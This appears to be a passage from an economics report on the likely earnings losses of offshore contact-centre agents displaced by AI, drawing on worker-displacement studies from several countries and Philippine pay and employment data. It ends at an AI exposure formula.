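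The design can't show that technology caused any particular job loss. It would count a typist whose employer went bankrupt as displaced by technology, but would not count an accountant replaced by software if accountancy was growing overall. Such errors mix the two groups and probably make the penalty look too small. But workers in declining occupations may have had poorer prospects to begin with, which would make the penalty look too large.

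The 10-point figure may be too high because its comparison group leaves out people who lost their jobs later. The 5-point gap between the two displaced groups is less prone to this bias and more useful for judging how much technology adds to the losses from an ordinary layoff. Both figures describe earlier technologies, and AI may affect a different set of the jobs that displaced workers could take instead.

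### The telephone operators

The closest historical parallel to a contact centre is the telephone exchange, where operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work required a pleasant voice and patience with irritable customers. Most operators were young women, and up to 40% left each year. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, installed dial equipment in over half of the country's network. Callers could then connect their own local calls, so the company needed far fewer operators.

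Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effects of the switch from manual switchboards to dial because it reached one city at a time. In smaller cities, the switch took a few minutes and usually covered all subscribers. AT&T automated mainly because manual switchboards couldn't handle growing networks, and the exact timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

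Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 women who were already operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers traced them through a genealogy website where people had attached census records to their family trees. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

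Ten years later, operators in cities without a cutover were 24 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be telephone operators. The gap was 8 points smaller in cities with a cutover, and that difference is the estimated effect of the cutover. The table gives effects calculated this way.

| Effect of a cutover, ten years later | All ages | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 or over |
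|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −8 points | −5 points | −8 points | −12 points |
| Working at all | −4 points | −3 points (uncertain) | −3 points (uncertain) | −7.5 points |
| Typical pay of the occupation, if working | −5% | −6% | −6% | −3% (uncertain) |

These effects look modest because they average over every woman who was an operator at the first census, including many who would have left anyway. Among those aged 26 or over, the cutover removed 12 in 100 from the occupation and 7.5 in 100 from work altogether. If it harmed only women who would otherwise have stayed, more than half of those it displaced ended up without work. Averages could also hide severe individual losses in contact centres, where turnover is high.

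Most of the younger women who left the occupation seem to have kept working, but in jobs that typically paid less. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median pay of the women in it that year. Because this measure misses pay cuts within an occupation, the true losses were probably larger.

Few operators moved into related work. A cutover raised the chance of holding another kind of telephone industry job by only about 1 percentage point. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs and seven on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

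The young women who came after them did much better. Their employment rate did not fall after a cutover. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8 points. Those in their early twenties often found office work at similar pay, but teenagers were more likely to work in restaurants. The typical pay of their occupations fell by about 1% for the whole group and 2% for those under 21. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of lower wages in these cities, although their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

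The researchers think new demand for these workers is the best explanation. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found other uses for women the telephone company no longer hired. But in the cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after cutovers to dial service.

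The hopeful part of this history therefore depends on other employers wanting to hire the same people. Dial equipment could connect calls, but it could not type letters or serve meals. AI can do much clerical work in addition to customer service, so it could also reduce some of the jobs that people who can no longer become agents would otherwise take.

### Why average losses are often small

Automation usually affects a workforce more gradually than a mass layoff does. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) studied Dutch firms using records of their automation spending. The 2019 version covered 36,490 firms and about 5 million workers, according to Gizmodo's *The Trickle-Down Disaster of Automation*. Because firms tend to automate in occasional bursts of spending, the researchers could track how workers' earnings changed around each burst.

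Workers already at the firm became more likely to leave. In a 2020 draft, Bessen and colleagues estimated that these workers lost wages over five years equal to 10% of one year's earnings, or about 2% a year. That average includes people who kept their jobs. If, hypothetically, one worker in ten lost work and the other nine lost nothing, the same average would mean that each affected worker lost a full year's pay.

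An earlier version, *Automatic Reaction*, reports little change in wage rates, which suggests that most of the loss came from working less. Benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings, and older and longer-serving workers lost more than others.

Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. This difference may matter for contact centres, because software that drafts replies for an agent is more like an ordinary computer investment, while software that handles customers by itself is closer to automation. Total spending on AI would therefore be a poor guide to workers' losses.

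In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed entire careers in Sweden. They classified an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016, so the definition did not depend on what happened to the Swedish workers. Typists and office telephone operators were among the occupations that shrank. The main sample was about 877,000 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, and the researchers added up each person's earnings through 2013.

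Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years than people of similar age, sex, education, location and initial pay. When Edin and colleagues also compared similar occupations and industries, the loss was about 2%, and almost none of it appeared in the first five to ten years. This loss is smaller partly because the stricter comparison involves milder declines. Workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology on average. If so, both figures overstate how much the decline reduced earnings.

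Losses were small partly because many workers changed occupations. Only 29% of the whole sample worked in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and workers who started in a declining occupation were 11 percentage points less likely to stay in it than otherwise similar workers were to stay in theirs. Somewhat older workers retired slightly earlier. Employers could also shrink an occupation a great deal without many layoffs by hiring fewer newcomers.

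Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost much more, between 8% and 11% of their earnings. The simplest economic model of occupational choice predicts the opposite. In that model, the best typists lose the most when typing disappears, because few of them would be equally good cashiers, while the worst typists have little advantage to lose. Edin and colleagues can explain the result by adding a cost of switching occupations. People who earn little in one occupation may also take longer to find work in another, and a layoff forces them to look.

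### When the decline is fast

An occupation that loses half its jobs over 25 years shrinks by about 2.7% a year. If 5% of its workers retire or leave each year, employers can make the whole reduction by hiring fewer people. If the same half disappears in two years, the occupation shrinks by 29% a year, and departures at that rate cover only a small part of the reduction. Contact centres have much higher turnover, so departures would cover more of it. But many people quit one contact centre to join another, which becomes harder when all of them are cutting jobs.

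A fast decline also leaves many people with the same skills competing for the same jobs at once, often in the same city. Their lost wages reduce spending at local businesses that might have hired them. Edin and colleagues suggest that gradual decline does less of this damage than a sudden plant closure. They warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster than in their study, possibly while job opportunities worsen more generally. Even in Sweden, annual losses were larger during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

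Sweden also spends heavily on helping displaced workers retrain and find jobs. That can't fully explain the small losses, because Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise. Both averages cover everyone who started in a declining occupation, including people who were never laid off. The Swedish average of 2% to 5% is therefore probably too low for an agent who loses a job because an account closes suddenly, and the losses of displaced workers are a better starting point.

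## What happens to laid-off formal workers in poorer countries?

Workers laid off from formal jobs in Brazil, Uruguay and Chile lose roughly 40% to 50% of their formal pay at first, about as much as in Spain or Italy and at least twice as much as in Denmark. Those who find another formal job often earn only slightly less than similar workers within a few years, but many laid-off workers still have no formal job after five years. None of these studies covers the Philippines or India. The closest parallel to contact centre agents may be a group of young Ethiopian women who made clothes for American buyers.

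### Workers who vanish from payroll records

Most of these studies use payroll records that employers file with the government, which cover only formal jobs. As in Germany, people who disappear from the records may still be working, for instance selling food on the street. How researchers treat the missing wages can change the result completely.

Suppose 100 workers each earned $500 a month before a layoff and would still be earning that if they had not been laid off. A year later, 60 have formal jobs that pay $475, 25 do informal work that pays $300, and 15 have no work. The table shows three ways to treat the 40 workers who have no formal wage.

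| Treatment of the 40 workers | Average monthly pay | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count what they really earn | $360 | 28% |
| Count all of them as earning nothing | $285 | 43% |
| Leave them out | $475 | 5% |

Counting informal pay as zero overstates laid-off workers' earnings losses by half. Excluding workers who moved into informal jobs instead reduces the estimated loss to almost zero, even though they lost the most.

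In Brazil, leaving out informal income seems to overstate laid-off workers' losses only slightly. *Economic Shocks, Opportunity Costs, and the Supply of Politicians* (2024) followed Brazilians who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2009 and 2011, and found that their formal earnings fell by 45% in the year of the layoff. It also cites survey evidence that including informal income reduces such estimates by only about a tenth, which would turn 45% into about 40%. One likely reason is that informal workers in Brazil typically earn less than formal ones, according to *Labor Earnings Dynamics in a Developing Economy with a Large Informal Sector*. The correction could be larger in countries where more laid-off people turn to informal work.

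### What Brazil's records show

Leaving out people who didn't find new formal jobs can distort the Brazilian results much more. Pinho Neto, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Dismissal Trajectories and Challenges to Professional Relocation in the Brazilian Labor Market*, studied about 458,000 people aged 25 to 50 who had worked full-time for the same firm for at least three years before a mass layoff. Those who found new formal jobs earned 7.5% less than comparison workers after one year and only 1.8% less after five. But laid-off workers were also 24 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to have a formal job after two years, and 15 points less likely after five.

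The two results can be combined by assuming that 80% of the comparison workers still had formal jobs after five years, which would mean about 65% of the laid-off workers did. If everyone else is counted as earning nothing, the laid-off group's average formal pay would be about 20% lower. The true loss is probably between 1.8% and 20%, because some people without formal jobs had informal earnings. Even 20% may be a little too high, because the comparison workers had more education and longer tenure, so their pay might have grown faster anyway.

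Losses are much larger for workers with longer tenure. A follow-up study, *Post-Layoff Reemployment* (Pinho Neto, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026), found that people who had spent more than 15 years at the firm were 26 percentage points less likely than comparison workers to have a formal job five years later, and earned about 14% less if they had one. For people with three to five years of tenure, the figures were 13 points and 1.6%. This pattern helps explain why *The Costs of Displacement in Brazil* reports a much larger long-term loss, about 20% of monthly wages, for long-tenure workers. That estimate changed little when the researchers changed how they accounted for people who left formal work.

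In Brazil, university graduates lost more from layoffs than workers who had only finished secondary school. Five years after the layoff, graduates were 21 percentage points less likely to have a formal job than similar graduates who hadn't been laid off, and those who had one earned 8% less. For workers with only secondary school, the gaps were about 14 points and 2.6%. This may be because graduates had better jobs to lose and fewer equivalent ones to apply for.

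Studies disagree about whether workers laid off by large employers fare worse, which matters for contact centres. *The Costs of Displacement in Brazil* finds that the losses fall mainly on educated workers from big firms. Pinho Neto and colleagues found that workers from firms with more than 1,000 employees returned to formal work more easily and lost less pay than those from smaller firms. The first study covers only workers with long tenure, who may have risen further inside a large firm than they could elsewhere. Agents with short tenure have had less time to rise.

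### Young workers in Brazil

Contact centre staff are younger than the people in most mass-layoff studies. Santos (2026), in *Early-Career Job Displacement and the Gender Wage Gap*, followed about 602,000 Brazilians for up to 15 years after they lost formal jobs in mass layoffs between 1998 and 2004. They were 16 to 30 years old when they were laid off, and many lost their first job. Santos matched each of them with a worker of the same sex and birth year, with similar pay, tenure and occupation, at a firm without a mass layoff.

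In the first year, formal earnings fell by about 40% for men and 45% for women. Women were less likely to return to formal work quickly, and those who did return were slightly more likely to work part-time. After ten years, both sexes were only about 3 percentage points less likely to have a formal job than the workers they were matched with. But by then the men had larger earnings losses than the women, and they still had them after 15 years.

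Men and women had similar rates of formal employment by year ten, so the men's larger losses must come mostly from lower pay. Santos found that displaced men moved to firms with lower average wages. Brazilian men who keep their jobs tend to move to better-paying firms as they age, and women are less likely to, so a young man loses more when he is displaced. Long-term losses were concentrated among men who lost their jobs between ages 16 and 20 and men who stayed out of formal work for more than three years. Santos suggests that employers treat a long gap as a bad sign, but, as in Germany, weak prospects may also have caused the gap.

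To see what the payroll records miss, Santos used a household survey of people aged 16 to 22 who had formal jobs and then became unemployed. Nine months later, about 80% of the men and 70% of the women were working again. The men were about 10 points more likely than the women to be in informal work, and the women were about 10 points more likely to have stopped looking for work. The payroll records count informal pay as zero, so they exaggerate men's early losses more than women's, and the true gap between the sexes in the first year is probably wider than the recorded one.

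### When foreign orders fall

A temporary fall in foreign demand can also reduce workers' employment and wages for years. In *Adjusting to Transitory Shocks*, Fernandes and Silva (2023) used a 10% sample of Brazilians who had worked for exporting firms. They compared people whose employers lost a lot of foreign demand in the 2008–09 financial crisis with people whose employers lost less. Workers at the harder-hit firms spent fewer months in formal jobs, a gap that took about a decade to close, and their real wages stayed lower. Only low-skilled workers had clear losses, partly because the firms permanently replaced unskilled staff with skilled staff.

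These averages include people who kept their jobs, but they still show that workers received little government help. Unemployment insurance replaced 4.3% of the lost earnings and Brazil's main cash transfer programme another 1.7%, or 6% in total.

Formal employment fell less in places with more informal work. Fernandes and Silva suggest that informality gives firms and workers more flexibility in a crisis. Laid-off people moving into informal work can't explain the result, because the study counts only formal jobs and such moves would have made the fall larger. In Ecuador, where firing is harder, the same method shows smaller losses of work and no clear effect on wages.

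### Mexico, Uruguay, Chile and Indonesia

The Mexican evidence includes informal pay because it comes from a household survey, according to the World Bank book *Employment in Crisis*. *Labor Market Scarring in a Developing Economy* (Arias Vazquez and Lederman, 2025) found that people who lost jobs because a plant closed earned 10.8% less per hour after one year, and 7.5% less on average over nine years. These figures measure hourly wages, so they leave out pay lost while unemployed.

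Arias Vazquez and Lederman attribute 31% of the loss to stigma and the rest to losing skills that were useful only at the old employer. They estimate the loss twice on the same sample, getting 11.9% at first and 8.2% after removing fixed differences between workers. They interpret the gap as a penalty from employers who can't tell how good a laid-off applicant is.

A simpler explanation is that workers in plants that closed were already earning less than similar workers elsewhere. The same correction reduced the estimated average loss from 7.5% to 4.7% in an earlier version, *Plant Closings and the Labor Market Outcomes of Displaced Workers* (2023), and Arias Vazquez and Lederman treated the difference as bias in the first estimate. The 31% therefore can't be used to measure how much stigma matters, and the smaller estimates are safer to use. In the earlier version, highly educated workers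 initially lost 18.4% and less educated workers 9%, which resembles the Brazilian pattern.

*Job Loss and the Role of Public Policies for Vulnerable Workers* (Bergolo, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) compared workers in Uruguay who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 2007 and 2012 with matched workers at other firms. Labour income fell by about half in the first six months and was still below its old level five years later. Employment gradually recovered, so the lasting loss came mainly from lower wages. The records count income from informal work as zero, but only 17% to 20% of Uruguayan workers are informal, which limits the error.

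Chile, which the World Bank now classes as high-income, has a different pattern. *Job loss and earnings inequality* (Carranza, Prieto and Sehnbruch, 2025) used unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2019. Wages fell by 42% on average in the first month after a job loss and hadn't fully recovered three years later. The lowest-paid tenth lost up to 53% at first, while the top 5% lost little or nothing and some moved to better-paid jobs.

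The Chilean estimates of earnings losses may be too high, because the records don't show clearly who quit. Carranza and colleagues assume that people who went straight to a better-paid job left by choice. That rule also excludes laid-off workers who quickly found better pay because they were lucky or in demand, who are probably most common among the well paid. In Mexico, according to Carranza and colleagues, *What Happens to Wages After Displacement?* (Kaplan, Martinez and Robertson, 2005) found that long-serving workers who changed jobs during an economic expansion earned more than those who stayed. But the sample could include people who quit to take a better offer, which would hide losses among those who had no choice.

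There is less evidence from Asia. *Job Loss, Informality, and the Scarring Effect in Central Java's Labor Market* (Prajanti, Soliha and colleagues, 2026) uses Indonesia's August 2024 labour survey to study a province where garment and textile factories were cutting jobs. It reports that these shocks pushed more people into informal work, where workers were more likely to earn less than the minimum wage and to work more than 48 hours a week. Despite its title, the study can't measure lasting earnings losses, because a single survey doesn't follow workers over time. It is better evidence of the kind of work people find after losing a factory job. The sample also includes people who left their jobs by choice, and the largest layoffs came after the survey, in early 2025.

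### The Ethiopian garment workers

The most detailed study from a low-income country examines layoffs that followed a change in American tariffs. In January 2022, Ethiopia lost preferential access to the US market because of concerns about the civil war in Tigray. Orders collapsed at one clothing firm in the Hawassa Industrial Park, in the south of the country. At the end of August, the firm laid off nearly two-thirds of its staff, including everyone who had worked there for less than 24 months. Other factories in the park sold more to Europe and the Middle East and kept their workers.

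For *Mitigating the Consequences of Job Loss in Lower-Income Countries*, Hensel, Abebe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,410 of the women who lost their jobs and 403 women with similar tenure at a nearby factory. On average, they were 22 years old and had been in the job for about a year. Most had moved to the city for work. Nearly all had finished secondary school, and a quarter had some university education. Their savings came to less than half a month's wages.

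The researchers measured the effect of losing the job by comparing the second group with the laid-off women who received only their legal severance pay, worth two to three months' wages. Over the next 14 months, job loss reduced the share of women in paid employment by 46 percentage points on average and their labour income by about 60%. In the final month, employment was still 32 percentage points lower and labour income 46% lower. The researchers interviewed the women directly, so these figures include earnings from informal work, though few women found any.

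Spending fell by 10% on average, much less than income. Severance pay and money from relatives together replaced roughly half to two-thirds of the lost labour income. But the severance pay ran out, and by the final month spending was 14% lower. By then, job loss had raised the extreme poverty rate by 16 percentage points, from the 11% that Hensel and colleagues would otherwise have expected. A fifth of the women expected to have to repay the money from relatives.

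About 30% of the laid-off women had left the city by the end, mostly to go home. Only 21% of those who left had paid work, compared with 63% of those who stayed. Leaving probably made it harder to find a job, although women with poor prospects in the city also had more reason to leave. Hensel and colleagues estimate that migration and marriage together account for about a third of the final employment gap. Of the women who found work, 89% were in manufacturing and 73% in the same industrial park, so their recovery depended heavily on neighbouring factories that were still hiring.

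The researchers arrived only after the firm had announced the layoffs, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. If the laid-off women had already cut their spending in anticipation, the study understates the effect. However, evidence from an earlier shock in the same park is consistent with the study's findings. *The Impact of Firm Downsizing on Workers* (Hardy, Kagy and colleagues, 2023) found that job losses during the COVID-19 pandemic fell mainly on new hires, most of them women from rural areas, and that the effects on them persisted.

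### An experiment with extra severance pay

Hensel and colleagues also tested whether more money would help and whether its timing mattered. They randomly chose 451 of the laid-off women to receive an extra lump sum of 3,850 birr, more than two months' pay, and 488 to receive 810 birr a month for five months. The two payments were worth about the same after inflation, and women kept the money whether or not they found work.

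The table shows results for the final month. The first column compares laid-off women with those at the other factory, and the other two compare women who received extra money with laid-off women who did not.

| Outcome after 14 months | Effect of job loss | Effect of extra lump sum | Effect of extra monthly payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| In paid employment | −32 points | −10 points | No clear effect |
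| Labour income | −46% | −20% | No clear effect |
| Total spending | −14% | No clear effect | +6.5% (uncertain) |
| Left the city | +21 points | +8 points | No clear effect |

The monthly payments offset about 40% of the fall in spending, averaged over the whole period. The lump sum raised spending sharply for two months, but then most of the benefit disappeared. Economists surveyed beforehand predicted the burst of spending but not the fall in employment.

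Before the payments, the researchers asked the women whether they preferred a lump sum or monthly payments, and how strongly. The quarter with the strongest preference for monthly payments mostly said it would help them control their spending. As they expected, those in this group who got the lump sum instead spent 432 birr a month more at first than those who got monthly payments. Most of the fall in employment came from the other women. With a lump sum, more of them tried self-employment, went home, married or had children, and fewer wanted factory jobs again.

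For that second group, lower earnings don't necessarily mean that the money did harm. Some had wanted to leave factory work and could now afford to, but their departure would still count as a loss in estimates of long-run earnings losses.

When Hensel and colleagues offered the women insurance that would pay the same amount after another layoff, the average woman was willing to give up about four times its fair price. That price is an estimate, because it depends on how likely a layoff is, but most of the women would have paid it.

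### How close is the parallel with agents?

The Ethiopian women resemble offshore agents more than the men in the American and German studies do. They were young, had short tenure and held formal jobs that depended on foreign customers. A decision made abroad ended many of those jobs at once. The firm chose whom to lay off by length of service, so weak performance can't explain what happened to the women afterwards.

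Agents, however, are much less poor than the Ethiopian women, who earned about $73 a month from their main job after adjusting for low local prices. The pay range for Filipino agents starts at about $243 a month, even without that adjustment. An agent who loses that income may have to move or borrow, but is less likely to fall into extreme poverty. Agents also speak English and often live in cities with many more employers than Hawassa, which has 400,000 people. Many agents are men, who may fare differently from women after losing a job, as they did in Brazil.

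Agents could do worse than the Hawassa workers because AI could cut jobs at every contact centre at once, whereas the other Hawassa factories still needed sewing machine operators and Ethiopia's economy was growing by more than 5% a year. The Ethiopian study shows that a young worker with a year's tenure can have a severe loss that lasts more than a year, but it ends after 14 months, so it gives no estimate of how much of the loss remains after ten years.

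### Are the losses larger than in rich countries?

Laid-off formal workers in poorer countries tend to lose more work than those in the richer countries of northern Europe, but those who return to formal jobs don't seem to take larger pay cuts. In Brazil, laid-off workers lose 40% to 45% of their earnings in the first year, similar to the losses in Austria, Italy and Spain. Brazil's shortfall in formal employment after five years is 15 points, close to the 16 to 18 points in southern Europe, and includes some people who work informally. Those with new formal jobs lose 1.8% in wages, less than in any of the seven European countries.

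About a year after the layoffs, employment had fallen roughly twice as much in Ethiopia as in the United States or Sweden, according to Hensel and colleagues. Poverty may be only part of the reason. The Ethiopian women were much younger than the typical worker in the US and Swedish studies, many could return to their parents' homes, and only about half of young Ethiopian women with secondary education in urban areas have jobs. Data from a single factory aren't enough to tell how much each of these factors matters.

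Within countries, long-tenure workers have the largest lasting losses. Graduates lose more than others in Brazil and Mexico, while the lowest paid lose most in Chile. In Brazil, women lose more at first because more of them stop working. For an agent with a degree and two years in the job, education suggests larger losses and short tenure suggests smaller ones, but none of these studies reports results for that combination.

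The Brazilian workers with three to five years of tenure are the closest comparison to offshore agents among groups with five years of results. If they are a good guide, an agent who finds another formal job might lose only a few percent of pay. The larger risk is not finding one, because the Brazilian workers' 13-point shortfall in formal employment accounts for far more lost formal pay than their 1.6% wage loss. Agents' average long-run earnings loss would then depend mostly on how many return to formal work and on what the others can earn outside it in cities such as Manila and Bengaluru.

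## Who does offshore customer service, and what else could they earn?

A contact centre agent in the Philippines probably earns 20,000 to 30,000 pesos a month. Office clerks in formal firms average about 20,000 pesos, and people in shop and service jobs about 14,000, so a displaced agent's loss depends mostly on which of these jobs they can get. The figures are rough because official surveys report average pay for the whole outsourcing industry, which includes programmers and managers. The government and the industry also disagree about how many people work in it.

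### Why one count is 849,000 and another is 1.9 million

The smaller number comes from the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), which put IT-BPM employment at 849,058. The larger one is for 2025, so part of the difference is four years of growth. *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry association IBPAP counted 1.44 million full-time employees in 2021. So of the gap of about 1.05 million workers, roughly 590,000 comes from the method of counting and 460,000 from later growth, as the industry measures it.

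Writers often present the old official figure as current. Nearshore Americas' *The Big AI Pivot* lists 849,000 workers earning about 440,000 pesos a year, which both match the 2021 survey, next to the association's figure of 135,000 jobs added in 2024. Official figures take years to come out. The Manila Times (2025) reported the 2022 results in January 2025, and they put employment only 0.7% higher than in 2021.

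The gap between the two counts for the same year is harder to explain. U and colleagues note that the official survey covers only the formal sector, and suggest that the two sets of figures may use different samples of firms. The exclusion of informal firms can't explain much, because contact centres are mostly formal and often very large. The official count also includes only selected sub-industries, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap either. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2022 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* found 1.36 million workers in all administrative and support services, a sector that includes security guards, cleaners and travel agents as well as call centres. IBPAP counted 1.57 million in IT-BPM that year. Either the official survey misses many outsourcing workers or places them in other sectors, or IBPAP counts too many.

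Official revenue for 2021 was also only about half the industry's figure, so the disagreement isn't just about how to count workers. In the IMF working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) put outsourcing at about 3% of the workforce, which would have been about 1.4 million people in 2022. That is closer to the industry's number, but the share may come from industry data.

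Neither count isolates offshore agents. In the 2021 survey, the three call centre sub-industries had about 648,000 workers, or 76% of the total. AMRO, a regional economic research organisation, puts contact centres at 89% of industry employment in 2024, which would be 1.6 million people. Both call centre figures include supervisors and support staff. Some of the work may also be for Philippine customers, since the largest call centre sub-industry reported that only 45% of its revenue came from abroad. That share could be understated if some firms bill foreign clients through a local affiliate.

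Using a count of 1.9 million workers instead of 849,000 more than doubles the estimated national loss, assuming the same loss per worker.

### Where agents work and how secure their jobs are

Most of the industry's jobs are in Metro Manila, but 31% of its workers, or 486,000 people, were elsewhere at the end of 2022, according to the Manila Bulletin (2023). The newspaper reported significant growth in cities and provinces such as Cebu, Davao and Bacolod. U and colleagues attribute the spread partly to lower wages and rents outside the capital and partly to a shortage of college graduates to recruit within it. One company in Davao grew from fewer than 100 agents to about 1,500 in one year.

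Just over a quarter of Filipino workers hold a college degree, but recruiters look for graduates, which suggests that agents have more schooling than most workers. In 2022, women made up 45% of workers in administrative and support services, the sector that includes contact centres. Their share in contact centres may well be higher, because the sector also includes security guards, who are mostly men.

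Formal employment doesn't give agents much security. In Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*, Mylene Cabalona, who leads a labour association for outsourcing workers, describes a non-unionised industry in which firms dismiss people as soon as a client no longer wants them. As an advocate, Cabalona has reason to emphasise the worst cases, but this account fits the way firms use floating status.

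Agents' tenure depends strongly on attrition. If 35% of agents left their employer each year, whatever their length of service, and the firm replaced them, only 27% of its staff would have been there for three years or more, the minimum in most mass-layoff studies. With attrition of 20%, the share would be 51%. Real workforces have more long-serving staff than this calculation implies, because the people most likely to quit do so early. Some agents stay in the work for many years, including Cabalona, who has been taking calls since 2010.

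Tenure with one employer also understates experience. An agent who has worked for four contact centres in six years has short tenure but has spent six years building skills in the same occupation.

### What agents earn

Average pay in IT-BPM was 440,411 pesos a year in the 2021 survey, or about 36,700 a month. U and colleagues calculate that this is 39% above the formal-sector average. But the IT-BPM average covers everyone in the industry, including staff at software publishers, who averaged 2.47 million pesos.

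About three-quarters of the workers were in call centre sub-industries, which allows a rough correction. If the other quarter averaged 600,000 pesos a year, call centre staff averaged about 391,000, or 33,000 a month. An ordinary agent would earn less, because that average still includes managers and trainers.

The official average is also suspiciously unstable. It fell from 569,150 pesos in 2019 to 508,230 in 2020, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority, and then by another 13% in 2021. Agents probably did not take pay cuts that large while their industry was growing. It is more likely that the mix of firms or staff in the survey changed.

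For agents alone, Payscale's *Average Call Center Agent Salary in Philippines* gives a base salary of 240,000 pesos a year in 2026, or 20,000 a month. This is weak evidence because some of the entries must be wrong. The site's range for total pay starts at 16,000 pesos a year, less than a normal month's wages.

These sources support a working range of 20,000 to 30,000 pesos a month, with 25,000 (about $400) as a middle value. Even the bottom of that range is good pay by Philippine standards. It comes to about 900 pesos a day over 22 working days, and according to Cucio and Hennig, 700 pesos a day was enough to put a worker in the best-paid fifth in October 2022.

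### What the other jobs pay

Office clerks' pay comes from a 2024 official survey of formal establishments with at least ten workers, summarised in BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). The other two rows show daily pay from the January 2025 household survey, multiplied by 26 to give monthly pay for a six-day week. The Global Filipino Magazine's *With P1,300 daily wage, managers remain highest-paid workers in the Philippines* reports the daily figures.

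| New job | Monthly pay (pesos) | Loss if the agent earned 20,000 | Loss if 25,000 | Loss if 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk in a formal firm | 19,721 | 1% | 21% | 34% |
| Shop or service worker | about 13,800 | 31% | 45% | 54% |
| Cleaner, labourer or similar | about 10,800 | 46% | 57% | 64% |

Uncertainty about agents' pay affects the estimated loss as much as the choice of new job does. An agent earning 20,000 pesos who becomes a clerk loses almost nothing, while one earning 30,000 loses a third of that pay.

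The household survey also puts average pay for clerical workers at 739 pesos a day. This is a poor measure of what contact centre agents could earn elsewhere, because the standard classification of occupations counts them as clerical workers and the average therefore includes their own pay.

Small and informal employers seem to pay less for the same kind of work. Cleaners, labourers and others in elementary occupations averaged 13,506 pesos a month in the survey of formal firms and about 10,800 in the household survey, which covers employers of every size. A displaced agent who can't find a formal employer might earn about a fifth less than one who does the same work for a formal firm. The two surveys differ in other ways too, and neither figure includes self-employed earnings.

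Some outsourcing work pays better, but there isn't much of it. Staff in the main programming sub-industry earned an average of about 61,000 pesos a month in 2021. The three largest programming and IT sub-industries together employed about 78,000 people, or one for every eight in the call centre sub-industries. Most of these programming and IT jobs require skills that call centre agents would have to learn.

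Online freelancing lets an agent keep working for foreign clients without an employer, but AI affects that market too. Cucio and Hennig cite a 2023 study in which freelancers in writing-related occupations had 2% fewer jobs a month and 5.2% lower monthly earnings after generative AI tools were released to the public. Those tools have improved a great deal since then.

A displaced agent could earn more abroad than in the old job. Filipinos overseas sent home $37 billion in 2023, slightly more than the whole outsourcing industry earned. But U and colleagues count living with one's family as one of the main advantages of outsourcing work, so an agent who takes a job overseas may have no long-run earnings loss and still be much worse off.

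### How much of the gap reflects who gets hired?

Part of the industry's 39% pay advantage comes from location, because most of the jobs are in Metro Manila, where pay is higher. Formal workers there averaged 29,310 pesos a month in 2024, compared with 21,544 nationally and about 19,400 in the regions around Cebu and just south of the capital. A workforce with 69% of its members in Metro Manila and the rest in similar regions to those two would earn about 22% more than the national average, even if outsourcing firms paid no better than other employers.

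Adjusting for location this way reduces the 39% advantage to about 14%. For call centre staff alone, estimated to earn 33,000 pesos a month, the advantage almost disappears. The calculation combines different years and surveys, and it may adjust too much because Metro Manila's average already includes many outsourcing workers. But it suggests that the raw figure greatly overstates the employer pay premium.

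Differences in schooling and English probably explain some of the remaining gap. A graduate with good English who leaves a contact centre for an office job should expect to earn more than the average clerk. If these differences account for a third to a half of the 21% gap in the middle column, an agent who becomes a clerk would actually lose about 10% to 14%.

Agents are mostly young, by contrast, and young workers usually earn less than older ones, so comparing agents' pay with that of formal workers of all ages makes contact centres look less generous than they are. A better comparison for a 24-year-old agent is the pay in an entry-level job, which is the realistic alternative.

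A proper estimate would compare agents with other workers of the same age, schooling and city. The survey Cucio and Hennig used records pay, schooling and detailed occupation, so researchers could make that comparison for the Philippines. India's Periodic Labour Force Survey also records earnings, schooling and occupation. Until someone makes the comparison for India, the Philippine percentages are a poor guide to what an agent in Bengaluru would lose.

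### Which jobs are most exposed to AI?

The best alternatives to contact centre work may also be exposed to AI. Cucio and Hennig measured exposure by combining two scores for each occupation with Philippine survey records from October 2022, which include about 80,000 employed people in 436 occupations.

Felten and colleagues developed the exposure score in 2021. They took ten AI applications, such as speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension, and used survey ratings of how relevant each one is to each human ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its overlap with AI. An occupation's score is the weighted average across the abilities it uses:

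Exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ · Iⱼₖ · Aⱼ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ · Iⱼₖ)

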